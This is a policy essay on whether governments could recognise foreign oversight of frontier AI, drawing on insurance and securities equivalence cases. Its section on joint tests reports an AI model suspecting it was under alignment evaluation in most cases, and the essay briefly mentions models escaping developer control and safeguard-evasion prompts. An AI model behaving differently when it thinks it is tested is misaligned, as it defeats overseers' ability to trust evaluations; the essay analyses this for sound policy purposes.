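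Verdier accepts that recognition can work between two countries if both have developed markets, similar aims and similar capacity to supervise, and if their regulators cooperate much more closely than usual. A 2008 arrangement between the United States and Australia on stock exchanges and brokers met these conditions. The two regulators were to share detailed information and supervise firms together in "real time". Even so, the wider American recognition programme made little progress once the financial crisis deepened later that year.

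The EU and the United States do not meet Verdier's conditions on frontier AI because they differ in both their aims and their capacity to supervise. The UK and the United States are closer in expertise, but neither has a general regulator of frontier AI whose work the other could accept.

### Harm that money cannot repair

When American states stopped demanding collateral from European reinsurers, they accepted a risk they could express in dollars. In the earlier example, a letter of credit cost $500,000 a year, and without it an insurer would lose $40 million if its reinsurer failed. On those figures, dropping the collateral is worthwhile if the reinsurer's chance of failing is below 1.25 percent a year.

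The same calculation is very different for a severe AI failure. Suppose the AI Office saves €5 million a year by not repeating an American test for biological risks, and an epidemic would cost €1 trillion. The saving is worthwhile only if skipping the test raises the yearly chance of the epidemic by less than one in 200,000. These figures are invented, but no plausible figures would make the calculation easy, because nobody can measure an evaluation's reliability that precisely. In November, AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Money is also a poor measure of the loss. A guarantee fund can pay a failed insurer's customers, but it can do little for the victims of an epidemic.

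This is a strong argument, but it depends on how good the host's own test would have been. If the AI Office's evaluators would have missed whatever the Americans missed, skipping their test adds no risk. The AI Office's evaluators could even make things worse by passing a model that better testers would have stopped. The argument is therefore much stronger for the UK, which has skilled testers, than for a country that would have to start from nothing.

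### Findings that governments keep secret

The home authority may also refuse to share what the host most needs to know. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can break into software that power stations use. A full report would explain how to carry out the attack. The US government would want to protect its own power stations before it told anyone else, and its intelligence agencies might want to use the flaw themselves. Meanwhile, European power stations would stay exposed. Insurance supervisors have less reason to hide a company's weakness from foreign colleagues, because doing so may protect some local policyholders but does not give their government a weapon.

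Hosts have reason to care about this delay. In late November 2026, attackers hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing.

Verdier expects recognition to be difficult or impossible where the foreign regulator is not independent enough, because each side must trust the other with sensitive information. American vetting already involves the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency. Close allies such as Britain and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades, can partly solve this problem. The EU would find it harder because its treaties leave national security to the member states, so a French or Dutch intelligence agency might receive an American finding that the AI Office never sees.

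### The American request on British testing

In September 2026 the US government showed that it could interrupt British testing without changing any law. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Burnham and Trump had met at the United Nations on 22 September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna that same day, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

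A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. It also wanted to go first "because they're American companies", which the official described as existing policy for every new frontier model. Trump had said more bluntly that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). In July, Constantin had reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from the two developers.

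Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Accounts differ on whether the request caused this. Kommersant writes that Anthropic restricted access after the request, while Kelly treats the news of 24 September as AISI's second setback that month. The government may have made the request some time before Politico learned of it. Either way, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more foreign partners access, so AISI could not settle the matter with the company alone.

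The administration then changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for this privately and that the restored access covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House does not seem to have explained the reversal publicly. It may have been part of a broader softening, since two days earlier Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

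Only 17 days passed between the two reports, and the practical harm may have been small. But AISI is probably the most capable government tester outside the United States, and it lost access because of a request that apparently had no legal force. The UK had no statutory right of access. If British regulators had relied on American assurances, they would have lost their best means of checking them just when the American government wanted to keep the models to itself.

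The episode only partly supports keeping the decision at home, because it shows that the UK already depends on the United States, with or without recognition. A formal agreement could at least have included a right of access and a notice period before either side suspended it, like the consultation that the Berne agreement requires before Britain or Switzerland withdraws recognition. Without such an agreement, Narayan had to rely on lobbying.

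### How far domestic law already reaches

The EU does not need recognition to gain authority over foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most providers from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there to keep the technical documents and deal with the AI Office. A San Francisco developer with no European office and a worldwide turnover of €50 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €1.5 billion if it breaks its duties as a model provider.

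Other countries have also written laws that apply beyond their borders. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users and requires large foreign AI companies to name a local agent. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services that foreign companies offer to the public in mainland China, and the authorities can have a service blocked if it breaks the rules.

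This is an important difference from reinsurance, where a host has to rely on the home supervisor because it has no authority abroad. The AI Office already has authority over OpenAI. If it accepted American oversight in place of its own, it would be giving up the use of that authority, and it could reasonably ask for something in return. Early access to unreleased models and the less sensitive parts of CAISI's findings would be obvious requests.

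American AI developers may not push their government to make the concessions needed for recognition. Verdier found that American brokers had little reason to campaign for recognition because they could already do business in many foreign markets. AI developers are in the same position in Europe, though they would still welcome less paperwork.

Legal authority over a company also has limits. The Act's duties mostly begin when a provider puts a model on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the AI Office would probably have struggled to demand access to it. Yet thieves could steal such a model and use it against European hospitals before it went on sale in Europe. And if the US government forbade a developer to share a model that the AI Office had a right to examine, the company would have to break either American or European law. The Office could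 fine the company or remove the model from the market, but it would still lack the test results.

A host has even less control over models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to use every power the government has and to legislate where necessary, but admitted that open distribution makes it "impossible to be an isolated island".

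### Reserve powers and the cost of checking twice

Supporters of recognition reply that a host country can rely on foreign evidence and still keep reserve powers, as German authorities do over Bermudian insurers and as Caputo and colleagues proposed for the UK. This answers much of the sovereignty objection, because a minister who can stop a dangerous model is still accountable to Parliament for failing to do so.

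But a government can use a reserve power well only if it employs people who can recognise an emergency. Narayan drew the same lesson from the Industrial Revolution. Early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate Parliament created in 1833 had four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI now has more than a hundred technical experts. Most governments have nothing comparable, so keeping the decision at home would often mean deciding without evidence or relying on what the developer says.

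Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. A government that accepted would in practice be relying on a foreign overseer. It would also depend indirectly on Washington, because AISI can test unreleased American models only while the US government tolerates it.

Nobody seems to have measured what duplicated oversight of frontier AI costs. Verdier describes the burden in securities markets, where a company selling shares in two countries may have to file twice, pay two sets of fees, hire lawyers in both places and answer two regulators' questions, even if the rules are identical. There is no comparable account for AI developers. Public budgets do not help much either, since the £500 million set aside in the latest British budget covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing.

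Duplication may also make models easier to steal. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, has said AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If five governments each needed deep access to a model, thieves could have five more places to attack, though testers who worked inside the developer's own systems would add less risk.

Delay is probably the largest burden on developers. Five governments that each took a month to test a model would delay its release by five months if they tested in turn, but by one month if they all tested in the same month. Governments could avoid most of the delay by testing at the same time, without accepting one another's conclusions. The American request of September would have lengthened the delay, because it made British testers wait until the Americans had finished.

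## Can two AI oversight regimes be compared?

A host that relies on a foreign supervisor needs to know how far it can trust that supervisor's approval. Insurance authorities have tried to find out in two ways. EIOPA graded Bermuda's laws and its supervisor's work subject by subject. The IAIS applied an American method of measuring capital and its own international standard to the same companies, and checked whether both gave warnings in the same circumstances. Officials could try either approach on AI, but frontier AI oversight is short of the binding rules and supervisors with track records that grading needs, and of the agreed measurements needed to compare results.

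### How EIOPA reviewed Bermuda

EIOPA assessed Bermuda against 12 principles, which cover the supervisor's powers and resources, professional secrecy, licensing, company governance and public disclosure, changes of ownership or business, solvency, and the supervision of groups. EIOPA gives each principle one of five findings: equivalent, largely equivalent, partly equivalent, not equivalent or not applicable. A country must satisfy every principle that applies to it, but not every indicator under each principle. EIOPA then advises the Commission that the country meets the criteria, meets them with caveats, or must make certain changes first.

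The evidence for the first review came mostly from Bermuda. According to EIOPA's *Equivalence assessment of the Bermudan supervisory system* (2011), the Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA), which supervises the island's insurers, filled in a questionnaire, and EIOPA spent about three months studying the answers and asking more questions. Its assessors then visited Bermuda, met people from the industry and read some of the BMA's reports on individual insurers. These reports showed that the BMA had made the relevant checks, but not how. EIOPA could not have learned this from the questionnaire.

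EIOPA judges only rules that are already in force. It mentions planned reforms in its advice, but they cannot support a finding of equivalence "until the day of their actual implementation" (*Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/042*, 2015). The country must also show that it applies the rules in practice. In 2013 the BMA made 16 on-site inspections in a market with 306 commercial insurers. It had not inspected any of the 104 small commercial non-life insurers for two years, though it said it had met the managers of many of them.

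The table shows the grades for large commercial non-life insurers and for insurance groups. The 2011 grades come from the draft that EIOPA published for comment that August.

| Subject | Large non-life insurers, 2011 | Large non-life insurers, early 2015 | Groups, 2011 | Groups, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's powers | Largely | Largely | Largely | Equivalent |
| Secrecy and exchange of information | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
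| Licensing | Partly | Largely | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Governance and disclosure | Partly | Largely | Partly | Largely |
| Changes of business or ownership | Not equivalent | Largely | Not equivalent | Largely |
| Solvency | Largely, subject to new valuation rules | Largely | Largely, subject to new valuation rules | Largely |
| Scope of group supervision | Not assessed | Not assessed | Equivalent | Equivalent |
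| Cooperation with other supervisors | Not assessed | Not assessed | Partly | Equivalent |

The grades are less exact than they look. EIOPA calls the BMA's powers over groups "equivalent" in its summary but "largely equivalent" in the detailed chapter. In 2015 it graded the solvency rules for large non-life insurers "largely equivalent", although it said it could not reach a positive conclusion on how they valued their assets and liabilities. Insurers could choose between several valuation standards, so their figures were not comparable even with one another.

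The overall advice is also more lenient than the method suggests. Bermuda was supposed to satisfy every applicable principle. In its 2011 draft, EIOPA found Bermuda not equivalent on changes of business or ownership, but still advised, with caveats, that it met the criteria for commercial non-life insurers. The final advice of October 2011 kept this overall result, according to Milliman's *EIOPA advice to the European Commission on equivalence* (2011), a summary by an actuarial consultancy. EIOPA describes its assessments as flexible, and that flexibility seems to have allowed Bermuda to pass despite failing a principle.

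EIOPA was stricter about practices that had no basis in law. No Bermudian law required insurers to tell the BMA when they changed their business plans. The BMA had procedures for such changes, but EIOPA wanted legally binding criteria in place of "internal and unpublished supervisory practice". In 2015 EIOPA marked Bermuda down because the law did not require an insurer to have its real head office on the island, even though the BMA said it had never let a large insurer operate without one. An assessor who applied this standard to the United States would have to reject the White House's testing framework for AI, however well it works, because it is unpublished and voluntary.

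Bermuda's insurers thought EIOPA's review was too detailed. Their trade association, ABIR, said in its *Comments Template on EIOPA-CP-04/11* (2011) that it had expected EIOPA to concentrate on principles and regulatory outcomes, especially as the EU had not yet finished its own detailed rules. ABIR stood to gain from an easier test, but its complaint was reasonable because EIOPA was comparing Bermuda with rules that could still change. The AI Act, which the EU amended in July, would pose the same problem today.

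### The excluded insurers and the final decision

Captives, the insurers owned by the companies they insure, made up about two-thirds of the 1,206 insurers registered in Bermuda at the end of 2013. The 2011 draft found their solvency rules not equivalent, because captives had to meet only a minimum capital requirement that did not depend on risk and could be very low for a risky insurer. ECIROA, an association of captive owners, called the criticism of the BMA's approach disappointing in its *Comments Template on EIOPA-CP-04/11* (2011). Solvency II itself allows lighter treatment of captives, because a captive's failure mostly hurts its owner.

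To satisfy the EU, Bermuda tightened its rules for commercial insurers, which would be at a disadvantage in Europe without equivalence, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Solvency II Equivalence FAQs* (2016). It did not tighten its rules for captives. EIOPA left captives out of the 2015 review, and the Commission left them out of its decision. This let Bermuda keep a separate regime for companies that did not need European recognition.

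A host could divide an AI regime in the same way. For example, the EU might recognise American oversight only for developers that have testing agreements with CAISI. Leaving out models that a company uses only internally would be much riskier, although they look most like captives. If thieves steal such a model, or it escapes its developer's control, the victims may have no connection with the company.

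In July 2015 Bermuda passed laws that dealt with most of EIOPA's remaining objections. They required commercial insurers to have a head office in Bermuda, publish reports on their financial condition and value their assets and debts on a common economic basis. When the BMA tested the valuation rules on 65 insurers and groups before introducing them, non-life insurers' solvency ratios fell significantly, partly because of how the insurers had prepared their figures. EIOPA gave no new grades because most of the rules were to take effect on 1 January 2016. It advised that the main gaps in the law would close on that date, but that it could not yet judge how the BMA would apply the rules.

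On 26 November 2015, before the new rules took effect, the Commission declared the regime fully equivalent for commercial insurers. Both the rules and the equivalence applied from 1 January 2016. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) 2016/309* (2016) notes that the minimum capital requirement was not yet based on risk, and that the BMA would correct this for life insurers from January 2017. The rule about planned reforms therefore limited EIOPA's grades more than it limited the Commission's decision.

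The Commission's confidence was reasonable because Bermuda had already passed the laws and EIOPA had been questioning Bermuda's supervisor for nearly five years. But a host should be slower to count an AI oversight reform before seeing its results. An assessor can already read New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws, but nobody yet knows whether the officials in charge will notice a misleading safety report.

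### Testing results instead of rules

The IAIS had to decide whether an American calculation, the Aggregation Method, could substitute for its global Insurance Capital Standard (ICS). The standard treats a group as one company, while the American method adds up the figures each company in the group reports under its local rules. The two methods often produce different figures for the same group, so comparing their wording would have done little to answer the question.

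In 2021 the IAIS defined comparable outcomes as "similar, but not necessarily identical, results over time that trigger supervisory action". IAIS's *Report on the Aggregation Method Comparability Assessment* (2024) sets out six principles for applying this definition:

- The two sets of results should move similarly as economic conditions change, though not necessarily by the same amount.
- Assessors should examine each part of the calculation but decide on the method as a whole.
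- The American method may be stricter than the international standard but not more lenient.
- Both calculations should cover the same companies in each group.
- The data should come from a representative sample of groups.
- The two methods should be similarly transparent to supervisors and the public.

The IAIS published detailed criteria in 2023 and then collected figures from ten groups. These were the nine American groups that counted as internationally active when the assessment began, including AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and MetLife, and one volunteer. The assessors compared results under six sets of economic conditions. For life insurers, these included the financial crisis of 2007–09, the start of the pandemic in 2020, and the rise in interest rates and inflation in 2022. The groups also had to describe events that would push their capital below the required level under each method. This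 was useful because two methods that give similar results for healthy companies can still give different results for failing ones.

For non-life groups, the American method was consistently at least as strict as the international one. It was usually less strict for life groups, whose solvency ratios (the capital they had divided by the capital they needed) were in some cases several times higher under it when interest rates were low. Some life groups fell below the minimum under the international method but were well above it under the American one.

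Suppose a life insurance group has $9 billion of capital under the international standard and needs $10 billion. Its ratio is 90 percent, so its supervisor should act. Under the American method, a more cautious valuation of the group's debts reduces its capital to $8 billion, but it needs only $4 billion. Its ratio is now 200 percent, so the supervisor has no reason to intervene. These invented figures show how a method can be stricter in one part and more lenient overall.

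The IAIS nevertheless concluded that the American method "provides a basis for implementation of the ICS to produce comparable outcomes". It relied partly on changes that had not yet happened, including a new way of adjusting local capital requirements and the gradual spread of newer American rules for valuing life insurance obligations. The United States promised to deal with the two remaining problems, interest-rate risk and the point at which supervisors intervene. The decision resembles a conditional pass, though the IAIS did not call it one. If the IAIS had strictly applied the principle against leniency to the method as it stood, the life insurance results would probably have failed.

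### What the United States did next

The NAIC, through which American state insurance regulators coordinate, set up a working group in early 2025 to finish the method. In August 2025 the group chose a formula for converting foreign capital figures to American levels. Suppose insurers in one country hold on average 150 percent of the capital they need, and American insurers hold 300 percent, because the two countries' rules add safety margins at different points. If a foreign subsidiary has $60 million and needs $40 million, the formula converts these figures to $30 million and $10 million. The subsidiary's ratio rises from 150 percent to the American average of 300 percent, but it still has $20 million more than it needs.

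The group also found that when interest rates change, life insurance debts valued under the newer American rules move in the same direction as under the international standard, but less strongly, according to NAIC's *Summary and Resolution of Comments on the Exposure Draft* (2026). The IAIS had counted on insurers moving business to the newer rules, but nearly two years later the regulators in charge could not find complete data on how much had moved. They now want the large insurance groups to report it.

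The NAIC did less about when supervisors should intervene. After industry commenters objected, the NAIC group deleted a draft passage about the ratios at which certain principles would apply. The final recommendation is to give regulators examples of how an insurance group's ratio could inform their discussions with the company. NAIC's *International Insurance Relations (G) Committee Aug. 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved the recommendations unanimously and sent them on for technical work. The recommendation does not commit American supervisors to act at any particular ratio, even though the IAIS had defined comparability by what triggers supervisory action. The supervisors do have other powers and may well act in time.

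The other work is also unfinished. According to NAIC (2026), only one recommendation was complete by August, a clarification to the manual for insurers' own risk assessments. The group had postponed its work on disclosure until the IAIS settled its standards, and the IAIS has now announced the final version. The IAIS's follow-up began with a questionnaire, which members were to start answering in early 2026, according to IAIS's *Newsletter November 2025* (2025). American regulators had completed theirs by August. Closer assessments of individual countries are due to start in 2027, so outsiders will not know for some time whether the United States has kept its promises.

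### The same test for AI

Governments could adapt the IAIS test to frontier AI, though none seems to have proposed it. They would give the EU and American authorities the same models and ask each which models needed stronger safeguards before release, rather than compare the AI Act with American policy. The authorities could test the models differently, as long as they required stronger safeguards for the same ones.

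Suppose the AI Office and CAISI each examine the same 20 models. The Office would demand stronger safeguards for five of them, and CAISI would do so for four of those five and for two others. They agree on 17 of the 20 models, or 85 percent. But the IAIS principle allows the other method to be stricter, not more lenient, so the EU could ignore CAISI's two extra warnings. It would care about the one model CAISI missed, which is a fifth of those the Office flagged.

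Five models are also too few to show how often CAISI would miss a problem. By the usual statistical standard, one miss in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 percent to about 70 percent. The IAIS had only ten companies but learned more from each by varying the economic conditions. Testers could similarly examine each model with its safeguards on and off, or with different software tools. This would help, although results from versions of the same model are not independent.

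A more basic difficulty is that the two authorities do not make comparable decisions. The AI Office can order a developer to change a model. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and no published rule determines what happens after a bad result. Insurance supervisors could check whether both methods put a company below 100 percent of its required capital, but AI officials would first have to agree what action each test result should lead to.

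### Grading the EU and the United States

Comparing rules is more feasible today. The conditions for provisional equivalence in Article 227(5) of Solvency II are a good starting point, because they are the EU's easiest test and the one that American insurance supervision passed in 2015. The grades below apply the main conditions to AI, using EIOPA's scale. They are illustrative, and no authority has made such an assessment.

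| Condition | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based requirements | Largely equivalent | Not equivalent |
| Reporting to the supervisor | Largely equivalent | Partly equivalent |
| Exchange of confidential information | Equivalent | Partly equivalent |
| Independent supervision | Partly equivalent | Not equivalent |
| Professional secrecy | Equivalent | Largely equivalent |

The AI Act is risk-based in that it puts heavier duties on developers of the most advanced models. But it has no equivalent of a capital requirement, and under the Code of Practice developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. American testing also concentrates on serious risks, but the federal government does not require developers to meet any particular standard of safety.

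The EU has binding rules on reporting, but much of what the AI Office receives is developers' own accounts of their work. American developers give CAISI information under their agreements with it, and Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. An assessor would need to see the legal basis for that duty before giving the US more than a partial grade.

The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality agreements. American law does not seem to forbid such sharing in general, and CAISI has tested models jointly with AISI. The American grade is lower because part of the work is classified and because a White House request interrupted British testing in September.

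The EU and the United States both have strong secrecy rules. EU officials must protect professional secrets even after they leave office. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without authority. That offence appears to cover serving employees better than former ones, but Article 227(5) requires secrecy duties for both.

Independence is the EU's weakest point. EIOPA looks for freedom from undue interference by politicians, government and industry, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which is led by politicians and negotiates trade with the United States. If the Office wanted to take an American model off the market during difficult tariff talks, commissioners would have a reason unrelated to safety to delay the decision. CAISI is even more exposed to interference because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which the president controls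 and which also promotes American industry.

On these grades, the United States would not qualify even for provisional equivalence. Including state law would help somewhat, and would be fair, since American insurance supervision also rests on state law. California's binding duties would count in the country's favour, though developers there write most of their own safety commitments. A planned federal statute could help meet the remaining condition in Article 227(5), that a fully equivalent regime is in place "or may be adopted", but it would not improve the other grades until it was in force.

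### Would an industry-funded supervisor be independent?

A 2026 proposal in the United States would create an industry-funded supervisor of frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and punishes offenders. Most brokers have to join and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

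The Bermuda review suggests that industry funding would not disqualify such a body. The BMA also relies on fees from the companies it regulates, and in early 2015 four of its ten directors worked in the industry. EIOPA saw a risk of these directors obtaining information about particular firms or influencing decisions about them, even though the rules required directors to declare conflicts of interest. It still found the BMA's powers at least largely equivalent for groups and most commercial insurers.

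However, Bermuda's fees came from more than a thousand insurers, while a handful of companies would probably pay for an AI supervisor. If five developers contributed equally to a $100 million budget and one left in protest at an inspection, the supervisor would lose $20 million. If 1,200 insurers shared the same budget equally, one departure would cost it about $83,000. Industry directors would also be a bigger problem at an AI supervisor, since an executive from one developer could learn about weaknesses in a close rival's unreleased model.

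The answer therefore depends on the law that establishes the body. If membership were voluntary and the developers chose the directors, an assessor should find it not equivalent on independence. The body could be found "largely equivalent" if Congress made membership compulsory, a public agency approved the fees and rules, and people from outside the industry held most of the seats and made all decisions about individual companies. It would also need its own secrecy law, because the rules for federal employees would not automatically cover its staff. With these protections, even an industry-funded body might be more independent of the White House than CAISI is.

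### What the joint tests have found

AI institutes have begun to compare their measurements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, has run three joint testing exercises, all mainly to improve methods.

In the first test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, ability to work in several languages and tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could affect the results.

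Singapore led the second exercise, which began in early 2025 and examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, French, Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Human reviewers and another language model scored the answers, and the model's reliability as a judge also varied. A host therefore could not assume that safeguards tested in English would protect people using the model in Telugu.

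The third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in several languages, and the UK led on cyberattacks. The testers ran tasks from public benchmarks on both downloadable and closed models. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because the outcome depends on the tools, time and number of attempts the tester allows.

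Two competent institutes can correctly report different success rates for the same agent just because they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a test system each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10 percent. One that allows ten independent attempts, and counts the test as a success if any of them works, will report about 65 percent.

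The exercises do not show how much two institutes' results would typically differ if they tested the same model independently, so the AI Office cannot use them to set a margin of error for a foreign report. The second exercise mainly compared languages, and the third concentrated on methodological problems. The United States took part in the first but is not named as a participant in the other two, which makes them less useful for judging American results. All three used ordinary knowledge questions, common crimes or public tasks. Agreement on these would be encouraging, but it would not show that institutes' results agree on biological weapons, where they can share much less information.

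Test results are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. If this suspicion makes the model behave better, two institutes could agree closely on a result that does not describe how it behaves in ordinary use.

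### What a regulator could compare today

The AI Office could already compare laws, reporting duties and secrecy rules. It could also compare test results for a named version of a model, if both testers recorded the safeguards, tools and number of attempts. Comparisons of test results would be most reliable for tasks with a clear outcome, such as whether an agent broke into a test system. A judgement about whether an answer gives serious help to someone making a weapon depends much more on the tester. With this evidence, the Office could accept particular American test results for particular risks.

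An EU assessment could not yet judge how strict American AI oversight is as a whole. EIOPA could look at inspections, staff and files at a supervisor that had existed since 1969. The AI Office and CAISI do not yet have a comparable record for outsiders to inspect. The two governments could start to build one by examining the same few models each year. Each would write down what it would require the developer to change before seeing the other's conclusions.

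## Does the threat of withdrawal keep a recognised regime strict?

A host judges a foreign regime once and may then rely on it for years. During that time the foreign government could cut its inspectors or go easier on a favoured company. In theory it will not, because the host could end recognition. Insurance offers no direct evidence of this, since the EU appears never to have repealed an equivalence decision under Solvency II. The EU has ended recognition a few times elsewhere in finance, but these cases do little to show that the threat keeps supervisors strict.

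### How recognition ends

The Commission can repeal an equivalence decision whenever it concludes that a regime no longer qualifies. It can also let a time-limited decision expire, but it has no obvious ground to refuse to renew provisional equivalence for a country that still meets the criteria. A treaty or other agreement ends when one side gives notice, normally after consultation.

If the host does nothing, a permanent decision, like the EU's on Switzerland and Bermuda, stays in force, while a temporary one expires. An end date means that those who want recognition to continue have to argue for it, rather than those who want it repealed. This should make the threat of withdrawal more believable, provided that the host can accept the consequences of letting recognition lapse.

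### The insurance record

The European Commission renewed provisional equivalence for the United States on 14 March 2024, more than 21 months before it was due to expire. It explained in *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) …/… of 14.3.2024* (2024) that businesses needed legal certainty well in advance. It had concluded, with EIOPA's help, that the facts behind its 2015 decision had not changed, and it noted that eleven more American states had signed the IAIS agreement on exchanging information. The commentator Lowet asked whether the renewal was linked to the IAIS's comparison of American and international capital rules, which was still under way. If the Commission had waited for the result, it would have known about the weak figures for some life insurers before it committed itself until 2035.

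The Commission then renewed recognition for Brazil, Japan and Mexico in September 2025. It extended Japan's recognition for ten years before it could see how the country's new solvency rules, due to take effect in the financial year ending in March 2026, would work. Brazil's supervisor operates under the finance ministry, although its council sets its general policies independently. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) …/… of 17.9.2025* (2025) nevertheless found that all three countries still met the criteria, which include independent supervision. As with the United States, the Commission kept the right to review the regimes at any time and to amend or repeal its decision.

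None of these governments had much reason to fear a refusal. Insurance Europe (2023), the European insurers' federation, lists the benefits of provisional equivalence for foreign insurers as "None". It says the benefits go to European groups, which would face a "very significant competitive disadvantage" without it. The federation welcomed a European commissioner's remarks of 28 June that recognition needed to continue. EIOPA did not report on Brazil, Japan and Mexico until the following year.

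The cases of Australia and Canada, whose recognition appears to have lapsed at the end of 2025, are harder to interpret. The Commission said in 2024 that it would decide on the remaining countries once it had EIOPA's assessments, but its list of recent decisions, last updated on 23 December 2025, contains no renewal for either. The Commission does not seem to have announced a refusal or criticised either regime, so other countries can learn little from the lapse about what they must do to keep their own recognition.

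Japan's temporary equivalence for reinsurance ended because the law ended that grade of recognition. Switzerland and Bermuda keep their full recognition. Bermuda has the most to lose because of its large European business. The Association of Bermuda Insurers and Reinsurers (ABIR) commissioned a report urging the EU to apply equivalence consistently (Shefchik, 2026, *Abir report urges EU to apply equivalence consistently*). It is unclear whether this report is Thomadakis's review of the same ten years. If it is, the review's favourable verdict calls for some caution.

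Bermuda rewrote its rules to qualify for recognition, but no case in insurance has yet tested whether a government stays strict after getting it.

### Swiss stock exchanges

EU law required European investment firms to trade most shares either on an EU exchange or on one in a country with equivalent rules. The Commission recognised Swiss exchanges for 2018, then extended the decision by six months. It made further recognition depend on progress in its talks with Switzerland on a broader treaty. When progress stalled, it let recognition lapse at the end of June 2019. Many commentators and the European Parliament regarded both the grant of recognition and its end as political, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Credit Rating Equivalence Decisions Repealed for Some; Reaffirmed for Others* (2019).

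Switzerland had prepared its retaliation, and from 1 July it barred exchanges in the EU from trading Swiss companies' shares. The ban let European investors buy those shares in Zurich, because the EU's rule allowed this if no exchange in the EU regularly traded them. The EU had meant to put pressure on Switzerland, but trading in Swiss shares moved to the Swiss exchange from London, which was then still in the EU, and other European centres.

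The EU did not get its treaty either. Switzerland broke off the talks in May 2021, a few months after it had agreed with the UK, which had left the EU, that Swiss shares could trade in London again. In 2024 the EU narrowed its trading rule so that it no longer covered most foreign shares. The dispute was never about the quality of Swiss supervision, so it gave Switzerland no reason to improve that supervision.

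Withdrawing recognition for political reasons also weakens other governments' incentive to supervise well. A government gains less from good supervision if it expects to lose recognition over an unrelated dispute anyway.

### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. European banks and insurers may use a foreign agency's ratings for regulatory purposes if an affiliate in the EU endorses them or if the agency is certified. Certification is open only to agencies from countries with equivalent rules. On 29 July 2019 the Commission repealed its equivalence decisions for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. It confirmed those for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States. A&O Shearman reports that these were probably the first repeals of any EU equivalence decision in finance.

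The five countries had not relaxed their rules. Australia still met the conditions under which the EU had recognised it in 2012, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1276* (2019), but the EU had tightened its own law in 2013. Australia did not, for example, bar a credit rating agency from rating a company that owned more than 10 percent of it. Nor did it require agencies to consult the market before making a major change to their methods, or to base their fees on costs. The Commission did accept Australia's protection of confidential information as credible, although the Australian rules differed from the European ones.

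The repeals had little effect on trade. No agency in the five countries had obtained certification, so none lost it, and endorsement remained available. Singapore announced the same day that its agencies' ratings would remain usable in the EU through endorsement (Mondo Visione, *Ratings Issued By Credit Rating Agencies In Singapore*, 2019). None of the five governments seems to have rewritten its rules to regain equivalence, probably because they had little reason to.

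MercoPress (2019) reported that Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the Commission, had told the Financial Times that the decision set "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence". Many observers took it as a warning to the UK, which was about to leave the EU. The decision is a weak precedent for enforcement, because the Commission acted where Europe had almost nothing to lose. By that July the Commission had adopted more than 280 equivalence decisions for over 30 countries, according to EU Reporter's *Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries*, so the five repeals amount to fewer than 2 percent of the total.

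The Commission was also slow. It repealed the decisions six years after the EU changed its law and 20 months after the European securities regulator advised that Australia's rules fell short. A frontier AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

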